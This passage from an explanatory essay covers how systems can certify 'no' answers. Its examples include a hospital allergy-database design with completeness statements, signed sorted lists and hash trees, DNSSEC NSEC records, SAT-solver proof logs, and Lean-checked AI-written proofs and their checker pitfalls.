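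Logic Tensor Networks give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If A and B have degrees a and b, "not A" has degree 1 − a, and a common choice for "A or B" is a + b − ab. Using 0.5 for "unknown" can then give the wrong degree for a compound statement. If "Mary is allergic" has degree 0.5, "Mary is allergic or she isn't" gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, even though it is certainly true. SQL has a similar problem, because it evaluates "A or not A" as UNKNOWN when A is UNKNOWN. A degree of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the network can't decide, that nobody tested Mary, or that her reaction was borderline.

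Using possible worlds avoids this problem but can take a lot of computation. Ten smudged words with two readings each give 1,024 worlds, and the number doubles with each additional word. Logic Tensor Networks are faster because they need only ordinary arithmetic.

### A design with a completeness record

A hospital could combine the more reliable parts of these systems. What most of them lack is a record of what an empty result means. Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, point out that the standard descriptions of knowledge graphs leave this out, and propose that publishers add completeness statements for individual relations, so that a program can check them before it relies on a query. Their paper is a framework with a worked example, and it leaves the engineering to future research. For Mary's hospital, the steps could be as follows:

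1. The language model fills in a form with the relation, the patient, the substance and anything the question presupposes. It can choose only from names that the database recognises. If "penicilin" matches nothing, the program asks the doctor what was meant. If no relation fits, it replies that the database doesn't record such facts.
2. The program looks for a recorded allergy and for a recorded finding that rules it out. Either one settles the question. If it finds both, it reports the conflict.
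3. If it finds neither, it looks for a completeness statement about Mary's list.
4. A scope check compares the patient, the type of substance and the date in that statement with those in the question. If the statement covers the question, the answer is "no", and otherwise it is "unknown".

The program also checks presuppositions, as CO-OP did, but it rejects one only if the relevant list is complete. It can then give all five kinds of answer:

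| What the program finds | Reply |
|---|---|
| A test that ruled out the allergy, or a complete list without it | "No, Mary is not allergic to penicillin." |
| No entry, and no statement that covers drugs | "Unknown. There is no record that anyone asked Mary about drug allergies." |
| A "no value" mark for the date of death | "Mary is alive, so she has no date of death." |
| A question about when she reacted, and a complete list of reactions without penicillin | "Mary has never had a reaction to penicillin." |
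| A complete inventory in which every drug fails a condition | "No drug in stock meets all the conditions." |

Fixed sentences like these keep the model from turning "unknown" into "no" when it words the reply. The system mainly requires staff time, because somebody has to interview patients, record what the interview covered and renew the statement when it expires. The computation takes one model call and a few queries.

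The model could still choose the wrong Mary or pick penicillamine from the list of drugs, and these errors would go unnoticed because both are valid entries. The program could make such mistakes visible by showing the doctor the patient's full name and date of birth and the drug it searched for. A false completeness statement is harder to catch, because every later step would work correctly and produce a wrong "no".

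Suppose the translation is right for 95% of questions, the completeness record for 97% and the scope check for 98%. These figures are assumptions, and Belardinelli and colleagues tested no such hybrid in ClosureBench. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three steps are right is

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

so about one question in ten would involve at least one error. Independence has little effect on this total. If no two errors ever fell on the same question, the figure would be 1 − (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.90, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 0.95.

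The assumption matters much more when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the system mistranslates five of every 100 questions and a reviewer catches 90% of wrong translations. On average, only half an error per 100 questions remains. But if the reviewer is the same model and misunderstands the same questions, it might catch only one of the five errors.

The total also doesn't show which patients the errors affect, as with incomplete allergy lists. If 5% of the queries wrongly return nothing, patients without the allergy still get the right answer. With 1,000 complete lists and 100 allergic patients, the system would be right about 995 people but miss five allergies. A hospital would learn more by running the whole system on patients whom allergists have already tested than by multiplying the scores of its parts. It would need to count the false "no" answers separately.

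## Negative answers that a machine can check

Tests on past patients can show how often a system gives a false "no", but not whether today's "no" about Mary is false. To make that answer checkable, the system would have to provide a certificate, which is data that lets a simple program check the answer without relying on the system that produced it. A certificate that penicillin is on Mary's list only has to contain that entry, while a certificate that it is not on the list has to account for the whole list.

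### One example against every case

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of the head of Meta wanting to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Finding such a group may be very hard, but anyone who has one can prove it by listing the 300 names. A program can then check that all 44,850 pairs are friends. If no such group exists, there is nothing comparable to list. Trying every group of 300 would show that none exists, but there are far too many groups to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

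NP is the class of yes/no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. The question about the 300 friends is in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that it isn't in coNP, which would mean that some networks without such a group have no short certificate to prove it, but nobody has shown this.

Many individual "no" answers are still easy to certify. If fewer than 300 users have at least 299 friends, no group of 300 mutual friends can exist, and counting each user's friends proves it. Absence is also easy to prove when the data is already sorted.

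### Proving that a name is not on a list

Suppose a club has the members alice, carol and dave, and somebody asks whether bob is one too. The club sorts the names and signs each pair of neighbours, with markers for the start and end of the list:

- (start, alice)
- (alice, carol)
- (carol, dave)
- (dave, end)

A digital signature is a number that the club computes from a text with a secret key. Anyone can use the club's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the text. To prove that bob isn't a member, a server sends the pair (alice, carol) and its signature. The reader's program checks the signature, then checks that bob falls between alice and carol alphabetically. If bob were on the list, alice and carol wouldn't be neighbours. In the same way, Mary's allergy list would have the pairs (start, latex) and (latex, end), and the second proves that penicillin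 isn't on it.

The reader doesn't have to worry that the server will forge a pair, because the server has no secret key. But it could send an old pair. If bob joins, the club signs (alice, bob) and (bob, carol), but its earlier signature on (alice, carol) remains valid, so the server could still use that pair to deny that bob is a member. Each signature therefore needs an expiry date.

For long lists, a hash tree replaces all these signatures with one. A hash function turns any text into a short string, say 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same result. For the sorted names alice, carol, dave and erin, the club computes

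h₁ = H(alice), h₂ = H(carol), h₃ = H(dave), h₄ = H(erin)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and signs the root. To prove that bob is missing, the server sends the names alice and carol, the hash h₃₄ and the signed root. The reader's program computes h₁, h₂ and h₁₂ from the two names, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the signed root. Any other names in the first two places would have given a different root.

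Doubling the list adds one level to the tree, so the proof grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The tree for a million names has 20 levels, and the proof for two neighbours needs at most about 40 hashes, or 1.3 kilobytes. For a billion names, the proof needs about 60 hashes.

Both methods rely on the club to sort the names correctly. If the club put bob after erin, alice and carol would still be neighbours, and the proof that bob is absent would still pass. An auditor with the whole list could find the mistake. Some systems avoid this problem by giving every possible name a fixed place in a much larger tree, so the reader only has to check that bob's place is empty.

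### Names that do not exist on the internet

The internet's naming system, DNS, translates names such as www.example.com into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to its answers, including negative ones. RFC 4034, a standard from 2005, defines a record type called NSEC, which is a signed pair of names that are adjacent in sorted order. If someone asks for bob.example.com, the server can return the record showing that carol.example.com comes directly after alice.example.com, so no name exists between them.

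The server also has to prove that example.com has no wildcard entry, which is a rule that supplies an address for any name not on the list. It usually does this with another NSEC record. Reiter made the same distinction between facts that nobody has stated and facts that nobody can derive.

Each NSEC record also lists the types of data stored under its name. If alice.example.com has an address but no mail server, its record proves there is no mail server. So DNS has separate proofs for a name that doesn't exist and for a name that exists but lacks the requested data.

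NSEC records compromise privacy because a stranger can ask for one missing name after another, collect all the pairs and reconstruct the whole list. RFC 5155, from 2008, introduced NSEC3, which sorts and publishes hashes of the names instead. The reader's program computes the hash of bob.example.com and checks that it falls between two neighbouring hashes. A stranger can still guess names, hash them and look for matches. This would be easy with allergies, since a computer can hash several thousand drug names in well under a second.

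NSEC3 also has an "opt-out" setting, which lets a domain's owner leave subdomains that don't use DNSSEC out of the list of hashes. A gap between two hashes then no longer proves that there is no such subdomain in between.

### Logs of a failed search

Proving that no treatment meets all the doctor's conditions is harder, because no sorted list contains the answer. Programs called SAT solvers handle problems of this kind by searching for yes/no values that satisfy a set of conditions. When no such values exist, they can write a log that proves it.

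Suppose that Mary's infection calls for doxycycline, rifampicin or both, under these conditions:

1. Mary gets doxycycline or rifampicin.
2. Mary gets doxycycline or doesn't get rifampicin. (The hospital doesn't allow rifampicin alone.)
3. Mary doesn't get doxycycline or gets rifampicin. (Doxycycline alone is too weak.)
4. Mary doesn't get doxycycline or doesn't get rifampicin. (Her other medicines rule out the combination.)

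The solver's log could have just two lines, "Mary gets doxycycline" and "contradiction". A checker tests each line by assuming the opposite and following the consequences:

- Suppose Mary doesn't get doxycycline. Condition 1 then requires rifampicin and condition 2 forbids it. The assumption fails, so the checker accepts "Mary gets doxycycline" as a new condition.
- Since Mary gets doxycycline, condition 3 requires rifampicin and condition 4 forbids it. The checker accepts "contradiction", so no treatment meets all four conditions.

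The checker repeatedly found a condition with only one option left and applied that option, without guessing, until two conditions conflicted. With two drugs, it could have tried all four combinations instead, but in a large problem each line of the log can exclude an enormous number of combinations.

Solvers produce these lines in their normal work. The standard method, conflict-driven clause learning, guesses some values, works out the consequences until it reaches a contradiction, and adds a condition that forbids the combination of guesses that caused it. The log is mainly a list of these learned conditions, with notes on which ones the checker can delete to save memory. The common format, DRAT, also allows some conditions that don't follow from the earlier ones but can't make a solvable problem unsolvable.

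A solver is a complicated, heavily optimised program, and its answer of "unsatisfiable" could be due to a bug. The checker is much simpler, and researchers have proved some checkers correct. A newer format, LRAT, lists the earlier conditions that each line of the log depends on, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. The annual SAT Competition requires solvers in its main track to provide a log with each "unsatisfiable" answer.

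The logs can be huge. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A valid colouring up to 7,824 takes one bit per number, less than a kilobyte. The log proving that no colouring works up to 7,825 took about 200 terabytes, though the researchers also published a 68-gigabyte version from which others could regenerate it. In 2017 Heule proved that five colours are not enough to colour the numbers up to 161 so that no a, b and a + b all share a colour. That proof took two petabytes, ten times as much.

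Better solvers won't always shorten the logs. Many proofs use resolution, a rule that combines two conditions into a new one, and for some problems every resolution proof is extremely long. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) adds an example from arithmetic. If NP and coNP differ, every proof format requires extremely long proofs for some unsolvable problems.

Theorists had also conjectured that the search itself must be slow in the worst case. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, there is some c > 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic version of the problem, needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in that case, where n is the number of yes/no values. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-written proofs that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's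 algorithm is at most a constant multiple of n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm counts the solutions, so it reports zero when there are none. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice, so hospitals and engineers will probably keep using the older method and its logs.

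### Proofs that something is impossible

The exponential-time hypothesis was a claim that no fast enough algorithm exists, and a single algorithm refuted it. Proving such a claim means ruling out infinitely many algorithms, including ones nobody has thought of, as Computational Complexity (2026) points out for P versus NP. A log can't list them all one by one. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recalls that people long "knew" that nobody could trisect every angle with a ruler and compass, but had no idea how to prove it.

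On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of an impossibility theorem that had been open since the 1970s, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For an n × n table, both formulas combine products that take one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. If a 1 means that a bed suits a patient and a 0 means that it doesn't, the permanent counts the ways of giving every patient a suitable bed. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion products, but a shortcut gives the determinant without computing them all. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

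Fortnow gives the exact result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit is a sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results. Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit for the permanent needs at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

operations for some constant c > 0, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent on the right eventually exceeds any fixed number, so the bound overtakes n², n³ and every other polynomial. It does so slowly. If c were 1, the exponent would reach 10 only when n was 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known circuits need about 2ⁿ operations, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The true cost could be anywhere in between, but it can't be a polynomial.

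On a first reading, Aaronson says that both proofs compress the problem and then use diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item in a collection. This is how a finite proof can cover infinitely many circuits. Turing's argument about whether programs stop also uses diagonalisation. For any supposed predictor of whether programs stop, it builds a program on which that predictor fails.

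Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and a program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's release has a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. A language model wrote the proof, but readers don't need to trust the model because the kernel would have rejected the file if any step had been invented.

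The method also works for an ordinary "no solution" theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a program could try numbers forever without settling it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. The proof follows Andrew Wiles's from 1995, so Claude's contribution was to put Wiles's proof in a form that a machine can check.

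### What the checker leaves open

A faulty checker can accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is still an open problem. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as evidence against storing proofs for separate checking, and knows of no case where an independent checker found an error that the main one had missed.

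The details are more favourable to independent checking. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs; Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report. Since October, Lean has also come with con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In November, Lean users turned to con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as its creator, Breitner, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

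A proof can also contain extra assumptions, because Lean lets a writer declare any statement an axiom. A reader therefore has to check which axioms a proof uses. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), another Lean-checked result about what small circuits can't do, includes an automatic check that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Mistakes in the statement are harder to detect. The mathematics blog Xena gives this example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

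∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

A Lean statement can look like Fermat's Last Theorem but be false, because Lean's ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove such a statement. Making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it can then have a valid proof. Of 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The Lean proof for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does.

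Anthropic reports that, for Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matches the one in Lean's standard library. New topics may have no standard statement to compare with. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean translations, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the original ones. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They also show that a Lean proof may not follow the written proof it supposedly checks. This matters to readers who want to understand the written argument, but those who only need the theorem can rely on the Lean proof if its statement is right.

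A correct statement can be narrower than people assume. VP ≠ VNP rules out computing the permanent with small circuits made of additions and multiplications. Fortnow points out that ordinary computer circuits could be much more powerful, so the theorem doesn't rule out computers finding the permanent quickly. Similarly, if someone drops "in stock" from "No drug in stock meets all the conditions", the doctor could wrongly conclude that no suitable drug exists.

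All these certificates concern a formal object, which may not match the world. The pair (alice, carol) proves that bob isn't on the club's list, but he may have paid his membership fee yesterday. The solver's log proves that no treatment meets the four conditions in the formula, but the hospital may have written down the wrong conditions. In mathematics, people can sometimes prove that the formula matches the problem. Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver in 2024 to settle a problem about hexagons among points in a plane, and Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues then proved in Lean that the formula represents the geometry. The hospital's conditions can't be checked this way, because nobody can prove in Lean that doxycycline alone is too weak for Mary's infection.

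### A certificate for Mary's "no"

A full certificate for "No, Mary is not allergic to penicillin", based on the pharmacist's complete list, would need five parts:

| Part | What it contains for Mary | What already exists | What the doctor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data version | the signed root of a hash tree over her record and the rules, with a date | signed hash trees | that this is the latest version |
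| Query | allergic(Mary, penicillin)?, with exact codes for the patient and drug | query logs and standard drug codes | that the query matches the question |
| Proof of the empty result | the neighbours "latex" and "end" | DNSSEC for names, prototypes for some SQL queries | that nobody stored the allergy under another name |
| Signed completeness statement | "This list contains all of Mary's drug allergies", with the pharmacist's signature and an expiry date | completeness statements and digital signatures, mostly in separate systems | that the statement is true |
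| Proof of scope | the same patient, a date before the expiry, and penicillin's entry in a signed register of drugs | formal tests for completeness statements | that the register classifies drugs correctly |

Every technique in the table exists, but nobody seems to have published a system that combines them for questions like this one. A program could check all five parts in well under a second.

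An empty result is harder to prove if the knowledge base has rules. A rule might state that anyone allergic to ampicillin is also allergic to penicillin, so the neighbours on the list aren't enough to show that a penicillin allergy doesn't follow from Mary's record. When the rules are Horn clauses about finitely many things, the program can send a set of facts that contains everything in Mary's record and satisfies every rule, but doesn't contain the penicillin allergy. The checker goes through the rules once. If they all hold, the set describes a possible world in which Mary's record is true and she isn't allergic to penicillin, so the allergy can't follow from the record. This won't work for every set of first-order rules, since no procedure can confirm every case of non-derivability.

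A model translates the doctor's question into the query, and a valid certificate for the wrong query is worse than none if it makes the doctor more confident. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a response came from a particular model. With such a proof, the hospital could show which model translated the question, but not that the translation was correct. No checker can verify the coverage reports that models write, either. The doctor therefore needs to see the patient's name and the drug beside the answer, as in the design above.

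Mary's record differs from DNS most in its completeness statement. The owner of example.com decides which names exist there, whereas the pharmacist can only report what Mary and her old prescriptions reveal. If Mary forgot a reaction, the whole certificate will pass even though the answer is wrong. A penicillin test would help catch this error, unlike another signature.

An answer of "unknown" also needs a certificate. A server that lost or withheld the pharmacist's statement could answer "unknown" about penicillin, and the doctor could not detect the under-closure. The hospital could prevent this by keeping its completeness statements in a separate sorted, signed list. To answer "unknown", the server would then have to prove that Mary's record contains neither the allergy nor a finding that rules it out, and that the list has no statement covering her drug allergies.
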